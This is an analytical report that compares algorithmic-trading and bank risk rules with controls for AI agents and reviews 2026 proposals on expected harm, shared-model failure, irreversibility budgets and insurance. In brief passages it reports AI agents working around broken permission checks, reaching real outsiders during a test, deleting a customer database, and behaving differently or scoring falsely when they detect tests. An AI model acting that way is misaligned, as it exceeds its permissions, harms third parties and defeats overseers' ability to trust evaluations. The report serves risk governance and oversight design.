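RTS 6 requires firms to check algorithms for disorderly trading, limit their orders and monitor them for disruption. These requirements concern an algorithm's effects on other people, not whether it forecasts prices accurately or makes money. Software that only chooses investments is exempt from the testing requirements if people then place the orders manually. The amount of testing therefore depends largely on what the software can do to the market. AI developers could apply the same principle to an agent's unintended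 effects, since an agent may damage someone's files while producing a correct answer.

The weakness of RTS 6 is that it requires firms to rule out unintended behaviour without specifying how much testing is enough. An AI developer would still need the statistical methods for rare harms.

Knight installed its code in stages, but this did not reveal the faulty server because the orders that used the flag all started on 1 August. RTS 6 requires tests before launch and also limits what a new algorithm may do. If an AI developer gives a new agent to 1 per cent of users, and they start 100,000 runs a day, a harm that occurs once in a million runs has about a 74 per cent chance of not appearing in the first three days. A small release limits the damage, but the developer shouldn't remove the limits merely because the harm did not appear in those three days.

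In February 2026, the EU's markets regulator, ESMA, updated its advice on these rules in a non-binding document, *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*. It suggests that firms consider new tests after retraining a machine-learning component, and warns that many small adjustments can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. A firm that uses another company's algorithm remains responsible for it and must be able to stop it without that company's consent. A business that runs an agent on a developer's model would also benefit from being able to stop the agent without the developer's consent.

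Evidence on how well RTS 6 works is limited. After a sudden crash in Nordic markets in 2022, ESMA reviewed firms' controls on outgoing orders. It found that most firms had them, but some of these controls were not robust. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority also found that compliance varied widely, according to *FCA*, a summary of its review by the law firm CMS.

### An AI test that reached real people

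In a July 2026 exercise run by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. The exercise is a useful comparison because the institute and Anthropic each published an account of it. The model often mistook outsiders for part of the test. Knight's live system had made the opposite error in 2011, when it treated test data as real.

| Control | Knight in 2012 | The institute's exercise in 2026 |
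|---|---|---|
| Second person checks the setup | Would probably have found the missed server | Little help, because internet access was deliberate |
| Separate test environment | Little help unless it reproduced the faulty server | Would have kept the model away from outsiders |
| Limits set in advance | A working position limit would have stopped the router almost at once | A list of permitted addresses could have blocked most contact with outsiders |
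| Staged release | Knight staged the installation but not the orders | Reviewing a first batch of runs would probably have revealed the problem |
| Live monitoring | Staff ignored the emails, and the screen raised no alarm | Could have stopped some runs; the institute added monitoring afterwards |
| Kill function | Could have prevented later trades | Could have prevented later actions in the same run |

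Staging the runs would have been particularly effective in the exercise. If each run independently had a 21 per cent chance of affecting outsiders, the first ten had about a 90 per cent chance of including at least one that did. Someone would have had to read the records of those ten runs before starting the remaining 33, and some harm might already have occurred.

Whether to use a separate environment is a harder choice, because sealing off the exercise would have made it less like a real attack. Trading firms have a milder version of this problem. They can replay recorded market data, but they can't fully reproduce how other traders would respond to their orders.

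A second check would have been more useful in Anthropic's four incidents with misconfigured internet access because, as at Knight, the people in charge were mistaken about what they had set up. A tester could have tried to open an outside web page from inside the simulation before starting the agent.

The effectiveness of monitoring and kill functions also depends on how quickly the harm happens. The deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds, so an alert that met the five-second standard in RTS 6 could have arrived with four seconds left. A person would hardly have had time to read it, so stopping the deletion would have required an automatic block.

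### Simulating a market full of agents

Many trading agents may sell at once even if each stays within its own limits. Suppose 100 funds each use an agent that has a 10 per cent chance of selling $50 million of shares on a day of bad news. If the agents decide independently, about ten will sell, for a total of about $500 million, and there will almost never be more than 20 sellers. If they all run on the same language model and interpret the news identically, there is a 10 per cent chance that all 100 will sell, for a total of $5 billion. Average sales and each agent's individual record are the same in both cases, so testing one agent can't show which case applies.

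The Bank of England is using simulations to study when trading agents would herd, meaning that they would buy or sell together. Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, described this work in an April letter, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026), after a parliamentary committee called for AI-specific stress tests. She wrote that financial firms did not yet use agents in a way that endangered the whole system, but that the risk could grow quickly.

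The Bank's partners are Germany's Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) describes an experiment in which language models and simpler rule-based programs manage portfolios in an artificial market. The researchers compare how the two groups interpret information, divide money among investments and respond to constraints over time. They also look for conditions that make the agents' decisions more or less alike. The project's poster adds that they will study effects under stress and try ways of changing the agents' behaviour.

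BIS lists the project as ongoing and has apparently published no results, so the project does not yet provide evidence on whether AI agents herd more than people or ordinary software do. The agents are also portfolio managers, so the results may have little bearing on a fast order router like Knight's. The agents could also distort the results by behaving differently if they recognize that they are being tested. Breeden (2026), in *Agents of change*, a June speech, acknowledged evidence that some models behave differently in tests.

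Breeden suggested that the simulations could also be used to examine remedies, such as a kill switch for a whole market or agents whose objectives include public policy goals. She doubted that a person could realistically approve every action an agent takes. By October the Bank was considering a stress test of AI's effects on finance (Claims Journal, *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector*, 2026). In November, Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, warned that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and make it harder to buy and sell (Jakubowski, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, 2026). The committee's November assessment also covered agents at different institutions reacting to similar information (Business Quarter, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*, 2026).

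AI developers could use the method to test agents outside finance. For example, a developer could place 100 copies of a coding agent in one simulated company and see whether they all delete the same files in response to the same misleading error message.

### Where trading software and agents differ

A trading algorithm can do little besides place, change and cancel orders. Each order has a price and a quantity, so a firm can set a limit in dollars and have a simple program enforce it. A general-purpose agent can write code, send messages and change permissions. A limit on the number of deletions would not have protected PocketOS if a single command could delete everything. A firm can stress-test a trading system by doubling the message volume, but there is no obvious equivalent for testing whether an agent will misunderstand an instruction.

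Some agents do have narrow tasks. A shopping agent can have a price limit for each purchase and a daily spending limit, and a duplicate check would stop it from ordering the same refrigerator twice. Agents that trade for small investors are even more like Knight's software, because their orders go through a broker that has to apply limits under the market access rule. It is unclear whether those limits are enough protection. In June, eight Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee asked the SEC what safeguards applied to such agents and whether Congress needed to act, according to Orrick's *Democratic lawmakers press SEC on broker-dealer and AI developer responsibilities* (2026).

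Another difference is that Knight's router did not look for ways around a control. A limit on orders leaving the firm would have stopped it, whatever the fault in its code. Anthropic's monitoring has found its model working around broken permission checks to finish a task. An agent with a command line and several access keys may try another route when one is blocked, so the developer has to restrict every system the agent can reach.

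Knight's fault was also easy to reproduce once someone knew the cause, because any order with the flag would trigger it on the eighth server. An agent, by contrast, may handle the same situation safely a thousand times and then make a destructive choice. A customer may also have no way to recover a database that an agent deleted, whereas Knight could sell its unwanted shares, though at a large loss.

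## Two 2026 attempts to translate bank risk rules for AI agents

Financial firms hold capital to absorb losses, but money can't restore a database whose backups are also gone. Two papers from the summer of 2026 disagree about whether AI developers can have anything like capital.

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, argue that bank risk rules can't be translated for AI agents. Both are Federal Reserve System economists writing in their own names, and they call the paper preliminary. A month earlier, Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposed three "buffer metrics" modelled on bank capital rules.

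### What carries over from banks

Nagaraj and Lee keep more of bank practice than Hsu does, who thought standard validation techniques were unsuitable for AI. They start from the 2011 guidance, although the agencies had replaced it four months earlier.

| Bank practice | Version for agents | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Model inventory | Register of agents, ranked by autonomy, reversibility and reach | Yes |
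| Three lines of defence | Builders, independent risk staff and auditors | Yes |
| Review of a model's design | Review of the agent's architecture and controls | Yes |
| Effective challenge | Independent red-teaming | Partly |
| Ongoing monitoring | Logs of behaviour, plus checks for changes to the underlying model | Partly |
| Diversification | Spreading work over many agents | No, if they share a model |
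| Capital | Controls on what the agent can do | No |

Nagaraj and Lee's ranking of agents is close to the one the OCC suggested in November. Red-teaming carries over only partly because attackers change their methods after the test. Monitoring has to account for suppliers updating a model without asking the companies that use it, so Nagaraj and Lee treat every update as a reason to validate again.

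The "yes" for the inventory needs a qualification, which one of the same authors supplied in July. In *Recursive Governance*, Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026) argue that an ordinary inventory goes out of date almost at once, because an agent chooses its tools while it runs and may depend on other agents. They propose that software update the inventory continuously and block any agent that relies on one that has failed a check. In their simulation of 17 agents, one failure blocked the six agents that depended on it and left the other ten running. In *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, Aldridge and Krawciw (2026) raise a related problem with trading agents that keep retraining, which after a few months may no longer behave like the versions the validators approved.

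### Actions, attackers and irreversible harm

Nagaraj and Lee give three reasons why the rest of bank practice does not work for AI agents. The simplest is that an agent acts, whereas a credit score is only an estimate. They therefore measure an agent's error by how far the damage spreads and whether anyone can undo it.

They also think the main threat to agents adapts. A recession may ruin a bank's forecasts, but it doesn't change in response to the bank's defences. Someone who plants hostile instructions in a web page will try new wording if the first attempt fails, so last year's success rate is a poor guide to next year's. An agent that recognises a test adds to the uncertainty. This reason applies less to accidents. The PocketOS case involved no attacker, and hazards such as a stray access key don't adapt, so records of past accidents should stay useful for longer than records of past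 attacks.

The third reason concerns capital. Suppose a bank lends $100 million and expects 2 per cent of it to default and 40 per cent of the defaulted amount to be lost. Its expected loss is $800,000, which it can cover with the interest it charges. It holds capital for much worse years. According to Nagaraj and Lee, capital works because losses and capital are both in dollars, a dollar of capital offsets a dollar of loss wherever the loss occurs, and later income can make up for lost money.

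An AI agent may cause privacy breaches and system failures as well as financial losses, and there is no agreed way to weigh these harms against each other. The controls against them aren't interchangeable, since extra reviewers can't make up for a missing backup. Units of the same control can also remove different amounts of risk. In Nagaraj and Lee's simulation, the first unit of review capacity lowers a measure of extreme losses by $4,056 and the last by $589.

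The lack of a common unit seems the weakest part of this argument. Courts and insurers put prices on privacy breaches and injuries, and banks already hold capital against fraud and lawsuits. Capital lets a bank pay its depositors despite a bad loan, but it doesn't undo the loan. An AI developer could similarly hold a reserve to compensate customers whose data its agents destroy. That would be fairer than leaving customers with the whole loss, and it would give the developer a reason to prevent future losses. But the reserve would not restore the deleted files, which is the point Nagaraj and Lee care about most.

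### A formula for expected harm

Banks estimate the expected loss on a loan by multiplying the probability of default, the share of the loan they would lose and the amount outstanding. Nagaraj and Lee adapt this to agents:

expected harm = probability of a harmful action × severity × reach

If the agent has a probability h of doing something harmful at each step, and each step is independent, the probability of at least one harmful action in T steps is

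1 − (1 − h)^T.

Severity depends on how much of the damage people can repair. Suppose a harmful action costs $500 for each customer account it touches. Monitoring detects 90 per cent of such actions in time, and staff can repair the damage from 80 per cent of those, so they recover 72 per cent of the loss on average, leaving $140 per account. If the agent can reach 2,000 accounts, a harmful action costs $280,000.

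With h at 0.0001, a 100-step task has a 0.995 per cent chance of going wrong, so the expected harm is about $2,800. A 1,000-step task has a 9.52 per cent chance, so the expected harm is about $26,600.

Under Nagaraj and Lee's formula, the probability of at least one harmful action grows slightly slower than linearly with the number of steps, although they write that it grows faster than linearly when h is small. Ten times as many steps made the probability 9.6 times as high. Doubling the steps turns a probability P into 2P − P², which is always less than double because some of the longer tasks contain two harmful actions but count only once.

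Risk could grow faster than the number of steps if h rose during a task, for example because the agent forgot an early instruction. If h were 0.0001 for the first 100 steps and 0.0002 after that, a 1,000-step task would have a 17.3 per cent chance of harm, over 17 times the chance for 100 steps. A developer could check for this by recording the step at which each harmful action occurs in its tests. If harmful actions cluster late in long tasks, results from short ones will make the agent look safer than it is.

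### When probability, severity and reach rise together

A developer might estimate the average of each factor separately and multiply the three averages. That gives the right answer only if the factors are unrelated. Suppose that 97 per cent of an agent's sessions are ordinary and 3 per cent are under attack, with these invented figures:

| | Ordinary session | Session under attack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
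| Probability of harm | 1% | 20% | 1.57% |
| Severity per account | $100 | $300 | $106 |
| Accounts reached | 10 | 30 | 10.6 |
| Expected harm | $10 | $1,800 | $63.70 |

Multiplying the three averages gives less than $18, but the true expected harm is $63.70. Attacked sessions are too rare to change any one average much, yet they cause most of the harm because all three quantities are worse in them at once.

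Banks call a version of this wrong-way risk, which is when a customer owes the most just as it becomes least able to pay. In Nagaraj and Lee's simulation, multiplying averages gives an expected financial loss of $838 per session, but the true figure is $1,775. Attacks occur in 3 per cent of sessions but account for 98 per cent of the worst 1 per cent of sessions.

The factors can rise together even without an attacker. People tend to give an agent wide permissions for the same long, complicated jobs that they find hard to supervise. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) offers some evidence. People were involved in some way in 87 per cent of agents' tool calls (single actions through a tool) on the simplest tasks, but in only 67 per cent on complex ones. A developer should therefore estimate harm separately for supervised and unsupervised work before combining the results.

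### The theorem about prevention

In Nagaraj and Lee's model, a company can review what an agent does, make damage easier to reverse, or make an action impossible, for instance by never letting the agent hold a key that deletes backups. Their main theorem is that if irreversible harm is common and severe enough, no amount of review and reversal will bring the risk within the company's limit.

The limit applies to the average loss in the worst 1 per cent of sessions. Suppose an irreversible event happens in a share p of sessions, with p below 1 per cent, and costs at least θ each time. Even if every other loss were zero, the average over the worst 1 per cent would be at least

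θ × p / 0.01.

In their example θ is $50,000 and p is about 0.59 per cent, which gives nearly $30,000. The company's limit is $2,500. In the simulation many of the irreversible losses are much larger than $50,000, so the average is $147,979.

The result follows almost directly from the assumption that review cannot stop an irreversible action. Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge this, and note that if review blocks a fraction q of these actions, the bound shrinks to (1 − q) of its size and prevention becomes partly replaceable. In an earlier simulation in the same chapter, they let review block 90 per cent of the harmful actions it examines. If review examined every irreversible action and blocked 90 per cent, the $147,979 would fall to about $14,800, which is still too high. Blocking 98.3 per cent would meet the limit, leaving aside any losses the company could recover. Two reviewers who each caught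 90 per cent and made unrelated mistakes would together catch 99 per cent.

Nagaraj and Lee chose all the parameters for illustration, and the result depends heavily on p. With the same damages and limit, the company would need no prevention if the irreversible event happened less often than about once in 10,000 sessions. An agent that ran ten million sessions a day could then cause nearly 1,000 catastrophes daily and stay within the limit. A limit on the worst 1 per cent of sessions is far too loose for a product used on that scale. In Nagaraj and Lee's earlier simulation, even heavy review leaves a 0.066 per cent chance of catastrophe per session, or about 660 catastrophes in a million sessions. They conclude that no percentage is tolerable for such an action, and that the company has to design the agent so that it cannot take it.

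This is good advice for cases such as a deleted database, though the theorem adds little to it. It is also less demanding than it seems, because Nagaraj and Lee count a separate authorisation step, outside the agent's control, as prevention. Requiring a person to approve every deletion of a backup would count, if the agent couldn't get around the approval. Before release, a developer could list the irreversible actions an agent can take and check that at least one control acts before each.

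### Many agents on one model

A bank with thousands of unrelated small loans can predict its total losses fairly well, because unusually good results on some loans offset unusual losses on others. Agents that run on the same model may all fail together. Suppose a shared fault costs a company $10,000 per agent on one day in 200, while unrelated mistakes cost an average of $50 per agent per day. The average total is $100 per agent per day. In a very large fleet the unrelated mistakes even out, but the shared fault occurs on half of the worst 1 per cent of days. Those worst days cost an average of $5,050 per agent, however many agents the company adds. If all the failures were independent, that figure would approach $100 as the fleet grew.

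Nagaraj and Lee simulate this with 256 agents. One agent alone needs a buffer of $2,245. The buffer falls to $153 per agent if the agents fail independently and to $782 if they share a model. The paper describes the shared-model fleet as getting essentially no benefit from diversification. This overstates the result, since the buffer still falls by about two thirds, though it remains five times what independent agents would need.

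Measurements of real models support the concern. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), agents running on the same model had a correlation of 0.68 between their forecasting errors. With N forecasters and an average correlation ρ, the number of independent forecasters they are worth is

N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ),

so ten such agents are worth about 1.4. Using different models lowered the correlation to 0.40, which makes ten agents worth only about 2.2.

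Switching suppliers may therefore help less than it seems. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models from different companies pick the same wrong answers more often than chance would explain. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found that two highly capable models from different companies had more strongly correlated errors than two weak models from the same company. Nagaraj and Lee's main policy advice is to limit dependence on any single model. If the best models increasingly make the same mistakes, that advice will become less useful as models improve.

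However, Lee's earlier work found that AI agents follow the crowd less than people do. Lee and Hansen (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, repeated classic herding experiments with AI agents in place of people, and the agents relied mainly on their own information. Both findings can be true, because agents that never copy each other can still misread the same error message in the same way. Neither kind of study has tested agents with live databases, so the correlation between destructive mistakes is still unknown.

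### Mehta's three measures

Mehta's proposal covers advanced models that developers use inside their own companies, and leaves released products for a second phase. Developers often use a model internally before they sell it, so the proposal's measures could still inform a release decision. A government coordinator would collect them, and poor results would automatically trigger tighter controls, much as riskier assets oblige a bank to hold more capital. Controls would also tighten across the industry when capabilities advanced quickly.

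The measure of potential damage is compute-at-risk:

compute-at-risk = training compute × autonomy × reach

Training compute is the number of calculations used to train the model. Autonomy and reach run from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most autonomous or most widely used system in the industry. Mehta gives the example of an invented Model X, a research agent with about 400 users inside one company. It took 3 × 10^26 calculations to train and has an autonomy of 0.70 and a reach of 0.15. Multiplying the three numbers gives 3.15 × 10^25.

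The developer has disclosed only part of what Model X can access, so the coordinator uses the upper end of the plausible range, 0.85 for autonomy and 0.25 for reach. This doubles compute-at-risk to 6.4 × 10^25, so the incomplete disclosure puts Model X in the strictest tier, which starts at 5 × 10^25. This approach gives developers a sensible incentive to disclose more, and bank validators could use it too.

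To measure how well people have tested the model, Mehta counts red-team hours and weights them for independence and access:

| Testers | Hours | Independence | Access | Weighted hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own team | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| Outside contractors | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| Government institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |

The total is 588, short of the 1,000 that the strictest tier requires. Model X also scores 0.62 on robustness, below the minimum of 0.75. Robustness measures, from 0 to 1, how consistently the model behaves safely under attack and in unfamiliar situations. The coordinator would therefore restrict the agent's network access, stop it from writing to the company's software pipeline until an independent audit, and bar the developer from giving it more users or tools. Mehta made up all the weights and thresholds, and they would have to be replaced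 through a pilot.

### How a developer could game the measures

Mehta expects developers to game the measures, as banks have gamed their own risk estimates. One response in banking is the output floor, which stops a bank's own calculation of its risk-weighted assets from going below 72.5 per cent of a standard formula's result. If a bank's model gives $50 billion and the standard formula gives $100 billion, the bank has to use $72.5 billion. As an equivalent, Mehta suggests standard tables for autonomy and reach, with audits and publication of both the developer's figure and the standard one.

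Copying the banks' 72.5 per cent floor would be a mistake. If the standard tables give a figure of 6.4 × 10^25 for Model X, the developer could report as little as 4.6 × 10^25 and avoid the strictest tier.

A developer could also split Model X into two slightly different models and connect each to half of the systems. Each would score about 3.2 × 10^25, although together they could do as much damage as before. Mehta would partly close this loophole by placing extra requirements on the largest developers according to their total footprint. Narayanan and Nagaraj designed their own risk score so that a long list of tools can't raise an agent's tier by itself, but developers will more often want to understate an agent's risk.

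The relative scale for autonomy and reach is a bigger weakness, because a score can fall without anyone gaming it. If a competitor released a product with twice the reach of any earlier one, Model X's reach score would drop from 0.25 to 0.125 and its compute-at-risk would halve. Model X would leave the strictest tier although it had not changed. Mehta considers it an advantage that the scale moves with the industry, but a fixed scale would be better for judging whether an agent might delete a customer's files.

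Compute also predicts this kind of accident poorly, because a small, cheap model would score very low even if it had a key to the live database and the backups.

The red-team measure rises with time spent testing, whether or not the testers find anything. Model X needs another 412 weighted hours, which the developer's own staff could supply by testing for about 1,370 hours. Ten people could do that in three and a half weeks by repeating attacks that had already failed. Mehta would discount repeated work but gives no formula. The access weights do give developers a useful incentive to grant testers more access. If the developer had given the contractors full access, their 400 hours would have counted for 84 more weighted hours.

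The robustness score comes from a standing set of tests, so an agent could score too high if it was trained on those tests or can detect that it is being tested. Sealed tasks would help only with the first problem. An agent might also score well by refusing most requests, which a separate measure of useful work would reveal.

### Buffers made of money

The controls that Mehta calls buffers make harm less likely or limit how far it spreads. None of them would pay for a loss, so Nagaraj and Lee would class them as containment. Mehta also concedes that AI has nothing like a central bank that can lend to the whole system in an emergency. On these points, the two papers differ only in how they use the word "buffer".

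Other researchers have proposed something closer to bank capital. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026) gives a company's agents a shared budget for losses the company could not recover. Before an agent acts, software outside the agent's control estimates the unrecoverable loss, charges it to the budget, and blocks the action if too little is left. *Insuring Every Action* (2026) similarly prices each action in advance and draws on a reserve that shrinks as agents act.

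Mohammadi and Bindschaedler simulated 50 purchasing agents, each allowed to place orders of up to $50,000, at a company willing to risk $250,000 in total. When a price alert prompted many of them to buy at once, every order passed its individual check, but the company's exposure averaged 2.4 times its limit. With 1,000 agents, it reached 48 times the limit. The shared budget kept every run within the limit but refused 86 per cent of the orders during the rush. A circuit breaker that triggered only after actual losses did worse, because the agents had already placed irreversible orders by then.

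The budget works well when the harm is an overpriced order. To price the loss of a database, the software would need data in advance showing that the backups were on the same system and what they were worth to the customer. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler also leave open how to price losses that share a cause. Even so, their design undermines the assumption behind Nagaraj and Lee's theorem, because it automatically reviews irreversible actions before they happen.

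Insurance is the other way to cover losses caused by agents. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that insurers could offer billions of dollars of cover by 2030 if they shared incident data. The group includes several insurers, which would profit from such a market. It warns that past claims will quickly become a poor guide to pricing, because the length of tasks that agents can complete is doubling about every four months, and suggests using test results as well.

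Shared failure is also a problem for insurance, which can compensate one startup for its lost database but is least dependable when many companies lose theirs together. Three suppliers provide the models behind more than 80 per cent of deployments, so one fault could produce claims from thousands of customers on the same day. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude shared risks they can't yet insure, such as losses from a failure at the model's supplier. For the largest losses, they suggest catastrophe bonds, government backing and a mutual insurer owned by the developers. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) would require the few leading developers to insure against certain catastrophes, and warns that letting them insure themselves would defeat the purpose.

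### What evidence could settle the disagreement

In practice, the two proposals differ on whether a developer can regain a dangerous permission. Under Mehta's rules, Model X could regain its access to the software pipeline after an audit and more testing. Nagaraj and Lee would allow this if people could repair the harm, but for irreversible harm above the company's limit, they would remove the permission regardless of the test results.

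How much this matters depends partly on how many actions are irreversible. Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls by its customers' agents and found that about 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible, while 73 per cent appeared to have a person involved in some way. Sending an email to a customer is irreversible, so banning all irreversible actions would make many agents useless. The developer has to identify the few that could cause serious damage.

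The 0.8 per cent figure may also leave out some of the worst cases, because Claude classified each call separately. If an agent deletes a backup and then the original, each deletion can look reversible on its own, but together they destroy the data. Researchers would need records of whole sessions to count such cases.

Mehta proposes exercises between attacking and defending teams. These would show how quickly companies respond to an incident, but not whether scores on Mehta's measures predict incidents. To test that, a coordinator could score several hundred past deployments using only what developers knew at the time, then check whether the deployments with worse scores had more incidents.

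Companies could directly measure how well review works. Suppose a company mixes 500 fake but realistic requests for irreversible deletions into the actions its reviewers see, and ensures that none can run. Reviewers who catch 90 per cent will miss about 50. Reviewers who catch 98.3 per cent, the rate that would meet the limit in Nagaraj and Lee's example, will miss eight or nine. The company could then show the same requests to a second reviewer. If each reviewer misses 50 and their mistakes are unrelated, only about five requests should get past both. If both reviewers are AI systems running on the same model, the number could be much closer to 50.
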